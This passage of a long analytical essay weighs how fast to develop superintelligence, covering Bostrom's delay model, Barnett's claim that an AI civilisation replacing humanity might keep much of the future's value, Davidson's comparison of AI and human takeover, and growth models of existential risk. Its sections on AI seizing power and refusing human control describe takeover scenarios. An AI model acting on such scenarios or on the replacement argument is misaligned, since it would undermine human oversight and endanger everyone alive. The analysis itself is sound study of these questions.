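Bostrom openly put off the impersonal analysis, warning that it "might never get done". He seems not to have published it. None of the selected papers on his website in August 2026 deals with the question, although the list could omit recent work.

The statistician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, regards this openness as a way to avoid responsibility. Readers will take away a case for racing ahead, he says, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out the consequences of one view. Haggstrom is particularly troubled that some of the calculations favour an immediate launch despite a 95 percent risk of doom. In the basic model, this happens only when safety research makes no progress.

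On the forum, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible moral view, and that studying the parts separately is useful. When a critic predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in support of acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. His defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but the abstract and conclusion present the surgery comparison as the right way to think about superintelligence, without the qualification that it applies only if future people do not count.

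Critics also object that the model leaves out much of what existing people want. Many would like their children to flourish and humanity to continue. Bostrom answers that concern for children and grandchildren favours delay, while concern for parents and grandparents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel. This answer works for relatives alive today but not for the wish that humanity survive, since few people have an opposite wish to balance it. Bostrom concedes that this wish needs a separate analysis.

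How strongly people hold that wish is disputed. A participant in the forum discussion argued that falling birth rates and weak action on climate change show little concern for the distant future, and cited a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another pointed to nuclear waste plans that cover hundreds of years. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people. He is probably right, but that does not mean they would be indifferent to extinction.

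Another objection applies the argument to earlier generations. Suppose a medieval alchemist had offered everyone a 5 percent chance of living 1,400 years and a 95 percent chance of extinction. The go/no-go model would have favoured accepting the offer, and everyone born since would probably never have existed. A person-affecting theorist can answer that those later people would not have missed out. Most longtermists will find that answer hard to believe, which is some evidence that they do not really hold the person-affecting view.

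Haggstrom's last objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence unless at least a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Forum critics raised a related objection to the surgery comparison, because a patient can refuse surgery. Bostrom answers that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision, whoever ought to make it. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a gamble that is good for the average person is fair to people who would refuse it.

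### Testing where a disagreement comes from

We can find out whether someone's view about pace depends on whose lives count by asking whether it would change if they gave future generations full weight.

For a longtermist, deaths from old age do not shorten humanity's future. The 2.5 percent yearly death rate in Bostrom's formula is therefore replaced by background risk, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from everything other than superintelligence. Suppose this is 0.1 percent, and a successful launch of superintelligence would end it. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is just under 1 percent instead of 19 percent.

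A person whose answer moves from 9 years to 38 was relying on a value judgement. If the answer stays at 9, the person must hold an unusual belief about the facts, and the next step is to find out what it is. For the answer to stay at 9 with these rates of safety progress, background risk would have to be about 2.4 percent a year, which would leave humanity with only a 9 percent chance of surviving a century. Somebody else might favour an early launch because they think superintelligence is already fairly safe, or that delay would not make it safer. Barnett doubts that delay would make it safer, so giving future generations full weight might not change Barnett's advice.

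One can also test people who want to wait by asking whether they would still want to if only existing people counted. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 80 percent likely to kill everyone, and that research removes a tenth of the risk each year, should want to wait almost 14 years even for the sake of people alive now, so their caution need not come from longtermism.

Self-interest is harder to detect. Binder (2021) warns in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. An ageing head of an AI company might talk sincerely about the long-term future yet prefer a launch date that suits someone their age.

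Many people will say that future generations count for something, but less than people alive now. Even a little weight can matter. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If existing people were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

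## Deciding whether a future run by AI counts as lost

The longtermist calculations so far have treated an AI catastrophe like an asteroid strike, as if either one would destroy all the value of the future. Barnett argued in 2025 and again in January 2026 that this is a mistake. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but AI systems that wiped out humanity would still be running afterwards and might build a civilisation of their own.

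### The replacement argument

Barnett's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Extinction matters astronomically, on Bostrom's argument, because it would stop life from Earth ever spreading through the cosmos.
2. AI systems that displaced humanity could still spread.
3. Their lives could matter as much as human lives.
4. An AI takeover would therefore be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not an astronomical one.
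5. So we should weigh the people AI might kill against the people it might save.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point cut would save 800 million lives in expectation, while about 62 million people would die during the one-year delay. A one-point cut would save 80 million, while more than 600 million people would die during the ten-year delay (Barnett says nearly a billion). This comparison assumes that AI would otherwise have saved everyone who dies during the delay, which is generous to the case against waiting.

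Barnett adds that any AI powerful enough to kill everyone could do just as much good, for instance by curing ageing. Such an AI would be capable of either, but how likely each outcome is depends on its goals.

Barnett's claim is about how much would be lost if AI replaced humanity, and he does not want that to happen. Some people do, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that their ideas have gradually gained momentum.

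An asteroid that wiped out humanity might not end all value either. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's essay, pointed out that aliens might later settle the space that humanity would have used. Another intelligent species might also evolve on Earth. If that took 300 million years, the delay would put only about 6 percent of the affectable universe out of reach, at Ord's rate of loss of one part in 5 billion a year.

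Calling human extinction an existential catastrophe doesn't settle whether a future run by AI counts as lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classifies extinction as one, but explicitly assumes that it would also end humanity's prospects. The paper states that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise this classification.

### A scale for the disagreement

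Let $v$ be the value of an AI-run future, on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and a good human-led future is worth 1. Where the facts are uncertain, $v$ is based on expected values. Barnett's argument works only if $v$ is close to 1. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) instead assumes that misaligned AI takeover, like extinction, leads to a future of roughly zero value.

The benchmark is a good human-led future, not the best possible one. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future could have only a tiny fraction of the best possible value and still be far better than today's world. If humans would achieve 0.002% of the best possible value and AI systems 0.001%, both futures look worthless compared with the best possible one, but $v$ is still 0.5.

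### Whether the successors would be conscious

Bostrom described a technologically advanced world with nobody to enjoy it as "a Disneyland without children". If AI systems feel nothing, a universe full of them is worth no more than an empty one on any view that puts all value in conscious experience.

Barnett's fullest answer is in an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), where "unaligned" means not sharing human preferences. The essay gives two reasons to think such AIs could be conscious. The first is that octopuses and humans are both widely thought to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it is probably not a rare accident. The second is that leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer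 could process information in the same way. Some utilitarians also think that satisfying preferences is what matters, so an AI with preferences might matter morally even if it felt nothing.

The octopus is decent evidence that consciousness can arise more than once, but weaker evidence that computers can be conscious, since octopuses and humans are both animals with nervous systems. Barnett considers an objector who thinks unaligned AI is only 70 percent likely to be conscious. To make up for the 30 percent chance that it is not, a future run by conscious AI would have to be about 1.4 times as good as a human-led one. In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett replies that it could be, because AI systems might be more conscious than humans or produce more value from the same energy and matter.

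General doubt about machine consciousness may lower $v$ less than one would expect for another reason. If no machine can be conscious, the human-led future is far smaller too. On Bostrom's figures, the same stars could support $10^{15}$ times as many simulated minds as biological people. Almost all the expected value therefore lies in the cases where machines can be conscious, and a 30 percent chance that they can't be hardly changes $v$. The doubt matters much more if it is only about unaligned AI, which might fill the universe with unconscious machinery, while humans might take care to create conscious minds.

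### What the successors would do with the universe

Whether an AI can suffer is a separate question from whether it would use the universe well. Paul Christiano drew this distinction in a 2018 post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, which *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* examines in detail. Christiano thinks optimists picture AI systems as our children, but that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. For example, an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing its own version of profit.

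Barnett answers that strange goals can still bring satisfaction. Wanting a luxury wristwatch is no nobler than wanting a paperclip, and a conscious AI might enjoy making paperclips. Barnett also doubts that the goals would be so strange, because developers train AI largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is valuable. *Paperclips Can't Fight Back* gives another reason for hope, arguing that AI systems with many different ultimate goals might find it useful to spread individual intelligences throughout the universe. But those individuals might not have good lives.

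Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, objects to this in the comments on Barnett's essay. He expects nearly all value to come from people deliberately trying to create good lives, because deliberate effort can produce far more value than any side effect of economic activity. Suppose resources used this way produce 100 times as much value as resources used in ordinary ways. If humans would devote 10 percent of their resources to creating good lives and AI systems none, $v$ is about 0.09. If humans would devote only 1 percent, $v$ is about 0.5. If AI systems would devote the same share as humans, $v$ is 1. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much $v$ can depend on a small minority's choices.

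Barnett thinks a human-run future is a low standard for an AI-run one to meet, because few people are total utilitarians, many would rather preserve wild nature than build on it, and most of the benefit of aligned AI might go into making the people then alive richer. Barnett also insists that happiness counts equally whether someone creates it for selfish or unselfish reasons.

Barnett is right about motives, but Greenblatt's case rests mainly on numbers. Ten billion humans living for themselves would add very little to a universe that could support $10^{23}$ people, let alone $10^{38}$ minds. Barnett says AI systems living for themselves could be far more numerous, but Greenblatt suspects that current training methods will produce AI that wants certain outcomes in the world and does not care about its own experiences.

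### Whose standards to use

Some critics of Barnett say that human values are our only guide to what is good. They argue that AI systems will probably care about other things, so the universe will be worse by our standards. Barnett asks whose standards those are, since people disagree and each generation replaces the last. Barnett has also suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see whether they still sound impartial.

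Human preferences are an imperfect guide. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that they are the right target for AI at all, and note that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. A more careful version of the critics' argument is based on what people would endorse after long reflection. Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to converge substantially on views like his own, and AI systems to do so less. His only support for this is a general argument about how training shapes AI.

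In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, used a toy model to argue that a human future is better in expectation than one run by unaligned AI, even when the AI's values are uncertain. The model has a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds 1,000, including Shah's. A future that weights every human set equally gives Shah's a weight of 1 in 1,000. An unaligned AI draws its sets at random from the million. If it draws $S$ of them, the chance that Shah's is among them is $S/1{,}000{,}000$, and its weight if included is $1/S$. The expected weight is therefore 1 in a million, however many sets the AI draws, so $v$ is 0.001 by this measure.

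The model gives such a low number because it treats values as all or nothing, so an AI with values very close to Shah's gets no credit. Barnett's claim that AI would absorb human moral concepts is a reason to give such an AI some credit. Shah also said that the model did not represent his views about how easily utilitarian values arise. Even so, we know that some humans hold the values in question, but not whether any AI will.

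Barnett replies that the same reasoning should make us fear our grandchildren. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so values change between generations, and anyone who wants to preserve today's values should try to keep today's people alive. Shah says he would dislike a future generation that glorified war and slavery, but he expects to have more in common with future humans than with AI, because they will share more of his background. He also thinks people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy. Barnett expects AI to feel pleasure and pain too, and thinks utilitarianism is simple enough for many kinds of mind to discover.

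### What a takeover would tell us

We need to know the values of the AI systems that have seized power, which are probably worse than those of AI systems on average.

Suppose developers are equally likely to build an AI with good values, whose future would be worth 0.9, or an AI with poor values, whose future would be worth 0.1. The average value of the two futures is 0.5. Suppose also that the AI with good values has a 5 percent chance of taking over and the one with poor values has a 35 percent chance, so the overall chance is 20 percent. Seven out of eight takeovers then involve the AI with poor values, and $v$ is only 0.2.

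Tom Davidson discusses this effect in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), but thinks it is moderate. Seizing power mainly shows that an AI won't accept human control, and it might still want a good future. If both systems in the example were equally likely to take over, $v$ would stay at 0.5.

Davidson is fairly optimistic because current models behave better than most people and developers can monitor an AI during training far more closely than anyone could monitor humans as evolution and society shaped them. But he worries that future systems will learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward getting things done rather than kindness. Such systems might waste large parts of the future, though he expects they would still create a lot of value by human standards.

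Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than a takeover by a person or small group using AI. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that earlier debates had reached the opposite conclusion. Even if Davidson is right, $v$ could be low, because the comparison is with a human dictatorship, which is much worse than a good human-led future. If a good human-led future is worth 1, a dictator's 0.3 and an AI's 0.4, the AI takeover is less bad than the dictatorship but still loses most of the value.

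### Why a high value does not settle the matter

If the probability of a takeover is $p$, and the future is otherwise a good human-led one, its expected value is

$$(1-p) + pv = 1 - p(1-v).$$

A probability $p$ of takeover is therefore as bad as a probability $p(1-v)$ of losing everything. The last column of the table uses the exchange rate for a billion-year future, where one percentage point of existential risk is worth about 10 million years of delay.

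| Value of the AI-run future, $v$ | Expected loss if $p$ is 20% | Delay worth cutting $p$ to 19% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30% | 15 million years |
| 0 | 20% | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5 million years |
| 0.9 | 2% | 1 million years |
| 0.999 | 0.02% | 10,000 years |

A longtermist who thinks an AI civilisation would be 90 percent as good as a human one should still accept a very long delay to make a takeover slightly less likely. A one-year delay that cuts $p$ by one percentage point is worthwhile unless $v$ is above 0.9999999. Nobody could know that two such different civilisations would be so close in value.

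This is a problem for Barnett's tentative conclusion that aligning AI is roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. The stakes remain astronomical even if the human and AI futures are roughly equal in value, since a slight difference either way outweighs the loss from delay. If $v$ is above 1, the AI civilisation is more valuable, and preventing a takeover makes the future worse.

Barnett's trade-off between people alive today covers everything that matters only if delay also makes no lasting difference. Barnett argues that it makes none, partly because effects over billions of years are so hard to predict. If a five-year delay only moved a takeover from 2040 to 2045, with the same AI systems in charge afterwards, $p(1-v)$ would not change. This is a better argument against delay than a high $v$, because it could succeed even if an AI-run future were worthless.

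Under the formula, the loss also shrinks if any AI that might take over would be a better successor. If $p$ is 20 percent, raising $v$ from 0 to 0.1 does as much good as cutting $p$ to 18 percent. Christiano suggested one very speculative method. Researchers would simulate evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, test whether its members were cooperative, and hand over control only if they were. The *Philosophical Cyborg* essay warns that the simulated people might fake their niceness, or suffer during the experiment.

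Christiano treats a good successor as a fallback if aligning AI proves too hard. He would rather build aligned AI because humans who remain in control can still hand the universe to AI later, after more thought, while a takeover is probably irreversible. Greenblatt similarly argues that someone with Barnett's views should be very keen on humanity voluntarily handing most resources to a carefully designed AI successor. Waiting a century to do this well would lose only about a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. The argument is weaker if humans would never agree to the handover, and Barnett's low opinion of human altruism is a reason to think they might not.

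An AI-run future could also be worse than an empty universe. Pain seems to have evolved because it is a useful way to control behaviour, and an AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of workers that feel pain for the same reason. But Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AI to cause suffering out of sadism or revenge. If $v$ is −0.5, one percentage point of takeover risk is as bad as 1.5 percentage points of risk from an asteroid that would leave the universe empty.

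## Working out whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

In his essay for Forethought, Ord found that the value of advancing all progress by a year depends on whether this also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose humanity has ten years left, and the value of each year rises steadily from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. After a one-year advance, the first year is worth 2. If an outside event such as an asteroid or the death of the sun ends humanity, the date stays the same, so the last year is worth 11 and the total rises to 65. But if humanity destroys itself on reaching a certain stage of development, it reaches that stage a year sooner. That leaves only nine years, worth 2 to 10, and the total falls to 54.

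Ord compares the earlier end to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving. You reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song. He thinks economists have overlooked the problem because their models usually let progress go on forever, so the album never ends. He also considers whether faster progress could lengthen the future by protecting humanity from natural disasters, but there is little natural risk to remove. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that this risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

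In the example, the leap gains 10 if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if it isn't. Someone unsure which applies should therefore welcome the leap unless a self-inflicted end is more than ten times as likely as a fixed one. For a longtermist, though, one year matters very little either way. A change in the chance that humanity destroys itself would matter far more, but Ord holds that chance constant in both cases.

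### Time spent in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with state risk. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which includes dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as making vaccines. Acceleration moves the world through the same levels of technology faster.

Suppose that one stretch of the path carries a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year. If the world takes 50 years to get through it, that stretch adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. If the world takes 25 years, it adds only 0.05. Adding up all the stretches gives

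$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA,$$

where $X$ is cumulative risk, $\delta(A)$ is the hazard rate at technology level $A$, and $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress at that level. Since speed is in the denominator, going faster through any stretch lowers the risk there and leaves the risk everywhere else unchanged. If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain anyway. In this model, faster is never worse for the chance of lasting survival.

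Faster progress can still look dangerous for decades, because the world reaches riskier levels of technology sooner. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that this could create the illusion that growth is risky. Someone who cares only about the next 30 years may then have a better reason to slow technology than a longtermist does.

However, the acceleration has to last. If a research boom raises the level of technology for ten years and a slump then returns it to its old path, the world spends those ten years at more advanced levels without getting past them any sooner. If those levels are more dangerous, cumulative risk rises.

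In this model, permanent stagnation eventually ends in catastrophe, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If the world were sent back enough times, one of these repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

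A commenter in an EA Forum thread, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, objected that stagnation might be better if risk is low today but would peak very high with further growth. But if stagnation held the risk at 1 percent a century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 years. If getting past the peak would lead to a billion-year future, continuing to grow is better in expectation as long as the chance of getting past it is above 1 in 100,000.

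This rebuts the case for stopping forever, but most people who want to slow down are asking for a pause. If the risk is 1 percent a century, a 20-year pause adds only about 0.2 percentage points. Nothing in the model offsets that added risk, because the model assumes safety improves only when technology advances, whereas supporters of a pause usually think safety would improve during it.

### Why richer societies may buy more safety

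So far the model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, speeding it up in the hope that it will start to reduce the danger is not very attractive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede this but answer that richer societies will give up more for safety. Aschenbrenner argues in an essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), that faster growth brings that shift forward.

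The formal version has a planner who can consume everything technology makes possible or give some of it up for safety. Giving it up might mean banning a profitable but risky process, or paying for pandemic detection. If $x$ is the share the planner keeps, consumption is $C = Ax$ and the hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}.$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ sets the overall level of danger, $\alpha$ is how strongly technology raises the hazard rate if nobody acts to reduce it, and $\beta$ is how strongly sacrifices reduce it. The model assumes that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, so the hazard rate would fall if people held their consumption at today's level and put all further growth into safety.

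How much consumption the planner gives up depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, doubling consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 35 percent as much as before. A catastrophe would also destroy more as consumption grows. So the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard rate first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich enough to clean up.

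Humanity has a chance of lasting survival in this model only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. Below 1, it levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

Their simulation starts in 1949, with technology growing by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1 percent today and starts to fall around 2049. The chance of lasting survival from today is about 65 percent. The planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year, so the model does not assume longtermist values.

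With these inputs, the long-run formulas have the hazard rate falling by only 0.4 percent a year, so it halves about every 170 years. Only around 8 percent of the cumulative risk still to come, which is about 0.43, comes before the peak. In another EA Forum thread, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter asked why the graphs in an earlier version covered hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk cover 20 to 100. The timescale matters because, if most of the danger comes from AI in the next 20 years, a safety budget that grows over centuries will come too late unless AI makes the world rich very quickly.

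Even so, the benefit of acceleration in the model is large by longtermist standards. If technology leapt ahead ten years today, the world would skip ten years of danger, and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. At the earlier exchange rate, that increase is worth millions of years of lost starlight. But slow growth can make catastrophe certain. With the simulation's inputs, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of lasting.

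Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that a proportional increase in the level of technology affects safety policy about as much as an equal proportional cut in the discount rate, so becoming richer works somewhat like becoming more patient. Longtermists who spend years persuading governments to care about the future could perhaps achieve something similar by making people richer. But growth lowers risk in their analysis largely because it brings strict regulation sooner, so the argument doesn't support leaving technology unregulated.

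### When the danger is in the steps

A new technology may be dangerous mainly when somebody first tries it. Waiting longer between turns of Russian roulette doesn't make each turn safer. To model this transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate also depend on the speed of progress, in proportion to $\dot{A}^{\zeta}$. If progress becomes $m$ times as fast at every level of technology, and policy doesn't respond, cumulative risk becomes $m^{\zeta-1}$ times as large.

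A cumulative risk of 0.35, for example, gives a 70 percent chance of survival. The table shows what happens when progress runs at half or double speed.

| Type of risk | $\zeta$ | Half speed | Present speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per year | 0 | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| Per step | 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Grows with the square of speed | 2 | 84% | 70% | 50% |

Risk might grow with the square of speed if running many dangerous experiments at once overwhelmed inspectors, or if one accident made the next harder to contain. The table also assumes that the world eventually takes every step. If all the risk came from the steps, stopping altogether would be safest.

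In *AI acceleration*, the newsletter Faster, Please! illustrates the case for speed by supposing that developing AI safely takes ten steps. Taking them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger that builds up between the steps, but the danger of the steps themselves stays the same. The newsletter also suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, but the model's basic result is about all technologies speeding up or slowing down together, rather than AI alone.

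Good policy can make fast progress safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once the planner has begun to pay for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

$$\zeta < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma-1}.$$

With the simulation's values for $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the limit is 5, so going faster would be better even if risk grew with the square of speed. But the limit is only 1 until the planner starts paying for safety, which happens around 2049 in the simulation. Real governments already spend something on safety, so that date isn't a literal prediction, but the argument is still weaker for accelerating now than for accelerating later.

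The higher limit also depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Wastewater monitoring for new diseases does this, because one system can detect leaks from every laboratory, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the savings, and they don't offer it as a thorough study of transition risk.

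### When safety keeps to the calendar

The basic result requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own example of how it can fail. Let the hazard rate be $A_t x_t$, where $x_t$ now stands for policies and tools that improve with the date, however advanced technology is:

$$x_t = (1+t)^{-2}, \qquad A_t = (1+t)^k.$$

Cumulative risk is then

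$$X = \int_0^\infty (1+t)^{k-2}\,dt,$$

which equals $1/(1-k)$ when $k$ is less than 1 and is infinite otherwise. If technology never advances, $k$ is 0 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If technology grows with the square root of time, the chance is 14 percent. If it grows in proportion to time, or faster, catastrophe is certain. Stagnation, which was fatal in the basic model, is now the safest choice.

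Many protections depend partly on how many years pass, rather than on how far technology has advanced. Diplomats need years to negotiate a treaty, and regulators often learn from accidents. If rules arrive ten years after the technologies they cover, doubling the speed of progress doubles the amount of technology that has no rules yet.

Ord's imagined leap moves institutions and moral norms forward too, so nothing falls behind. It is hard to think of a real policy that would do the same. More money for research, or AI systems that do research, would mostly speed up science and technology. The counterexample therefore deserves more weight than its artificial formulas suggest, though governments would still respond faster because of the added wealth. Which technologies to bring forward is a separate choice.

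Gan (2026) similarly argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slowing AI down adds months of state risk and does not by itself change transition risk. Safety research could make the extra time valuable, but nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides.

### From "faster is safer" to a safest speed

The argument has become more careful since Aschenbrenner's first draft in 2019. In that draft, as in the 2020 version, he argued that faster growth would raise risk at first but improve humanity's chances in the long run. He also warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

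By 2024 Trammell had joined as an author. The 2024 working paper claimed that acceleration typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, and separated the benefit of spending less time in danger from the effect of wealth. In July 2024, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Manheim, Bournakis and colleagues, 2024) summarised two expert evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research. One reviewer rated the paper 95 out of 100 overall, with a range of 80 to 99, and the other rated it 68, with a range of 60 to 70. The average across The Unjournal's evaluations is 75. The ratings are of the research's quality, so a reviewer could give a high one without believing that faster progress is safer. Both evaluations also came before the December 2024 text, which contains the results described above.

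The December 2025 version examines which growth rate would minimize cumulative risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes the main qualification, which is that the safest growth rate can be finite if running experiments faster makes them disproportionately dangerous. That rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

A simple example shows how much this leaves undecided. Suppose again that cumulative risk is 0.35 at the present speed, but that part of it comes from a constant annual risk and the rest from an annual risk that grows with the square of speed. Moving at $m$ times the present speed divides the first part by $m$ and multiplies the second by $m$.

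| Risk per year | Risk that grows with the square of speed | Safest speed | Survival at half speed | At present speed | At double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.07 | Double | 55% | 70% | 76% |
| 0.07 | 0.28 | Half | 76% | 70% | 55% |

Two longtermists could agree on the whole model and on a 70 percent chance that humanity survives, and still give opposite advice about the pace of technology. Each would think that following the other's advice would cut that chance to 55 percent. Nobody has measured how much of the real risk faster progress would raise and how much it would lower.

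If the safest speed is above zero, permanent stagnation is not the safest choice, but the present speed could already be too fast. 2PM overlooks this when it treats Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as proof that slowing down usually makes things worse, and that "risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say only that consumption and safety do not conflict until progress exceeds the safest rate.

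### Whether the danger is temporary

Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Ord have all defended some version of the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if we survive it. The idea is older than the growth models. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that longtermists rely on it more than they realise.

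If the risk of catastrophe is the same in every century, removing this century's risk adds one century to humanity's expected survival, however high the risk is. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in every century, forever. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all the risk from this century would raise that to five. If the risk is 50 percent in every century, removing this century's risk raises the expected number from one to two. An extra century is valuable, but the gain is astronomical only if later centuries are much safer.

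Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that other writers have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it, and they try to defend it with the Kuznets curve. Thorstad considers this the best argument for the idea, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post about a later paper of his. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. For example, consuming less would not by itself make a society safe from engineered pathogens.

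Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids this criticism, and it does let technology raise the hazard rate directly. But it still assumes that sacrifices can outpace the danger, since $\beta$ has to be larger than $\alpha$. Thorstad could restate his worry as a doubt about that assumption. If dangerous abilities become so cheap that a few people in a garage can use them, even a very rich and cautious society may not be able to make itself safe, however much it spends. Advanced technology might also make defence cheap, and we can't tell from the model which will happen.

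*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* roughly estimates the odds for biology. It gives a 25 percent chance that experts are right about the scale of the coming danger. If they are, there is a 50 percent chance that faster science could still bring the danger forward, and a 50 percent chance that science cannot make the world safe sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science makes things worse. The paper concludes that people should speed up science and reduce its dangers as separate projects. For a longtermist, 6 percent is too high to ignore. But the same odds imply at least as large a chance that faster science helps, so they don't favour slowing down either.

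### Rivals instead of a planner

Carl Shulman objects that in the growth models, one planner runs the world. If humanity chose its risks together, it would not spend money on nuclear arsenals. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear one another, and companies may cut corners on AI because they fear losing a race. Getting richer doesn't remove those fears. Several people in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* thread found this persuasive. One was glad that somebody had worked through the model but thought it probably shouldn't change anyone's beliefs very much.

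Suppose ten equal countries each pay for their own safety measures but count only the benefit to their own citizens. Each then gives preventing a global catastrophe a tenth of the proper weight. With the simulation's inputs, the long-run hazard rate is about six times as high as it would be under a planner who counted the benefit to everyone. If that weight stays constant, the hazard rate still falls by 0.4 percent a year as the countries get richer, so faster growth still lowers total risk in the model.

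The advice can reverse if faster progress makes the rivalry worse. A government that expects to lose its lead within months has less time for testing than one with a ten-year lead. Risk then grows more than proportionally with speed, as in the bottom row of the first table, and there is no planner to respond.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy can overturn their result, but say the failure would have to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They cite *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley argue that current policy is far from optimal, even for governments that discount the future in the usual way. So policy is already failing severely. The growth models are little help in judging whether this failure will last as the world gets richer, or get worse as progress speeds up, because that depends on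 politics.

### Putting Ord and the model together

Ord says that advancing progress is bad if it brings humanity's end forward, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration along a fixed path never lowers the chance of survival. Both can be right. If humanity destroys itself, a leap in progress may make that happen sooner. Otherwise, something external eventually ends humanity, and Ord's fixed end date applies.

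Let $S$ be the chance of lasting survival, $v_0$ the value of a year now, $v_1$ the value of the extra year gained at the end of a long future, and $V$ the value of that whole future. A one-year leap then changes the expected value of the future by roughly

$$S\,v_1 - v_0 + \Delta S \times V,$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in the chance of survival. The first two terms are Ord's. The last comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and it is usually much larger.

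In a simulation with a hazard rate of 0.1 percent, skipping a year changes the chance of survival, $\Delta S$, by about +0.065 percentage points. In a billion-year future, that is worth 650,000 years. If all the risk comes from each step of progress, $\Delta S$ is zero, and skipping a year is worth a few years at most, unless the last years of a long future are vastly better than today. If the risk grows with the square of speed, $\Delta S$ is negative, and the same enormous stakes are a reason to go slower.

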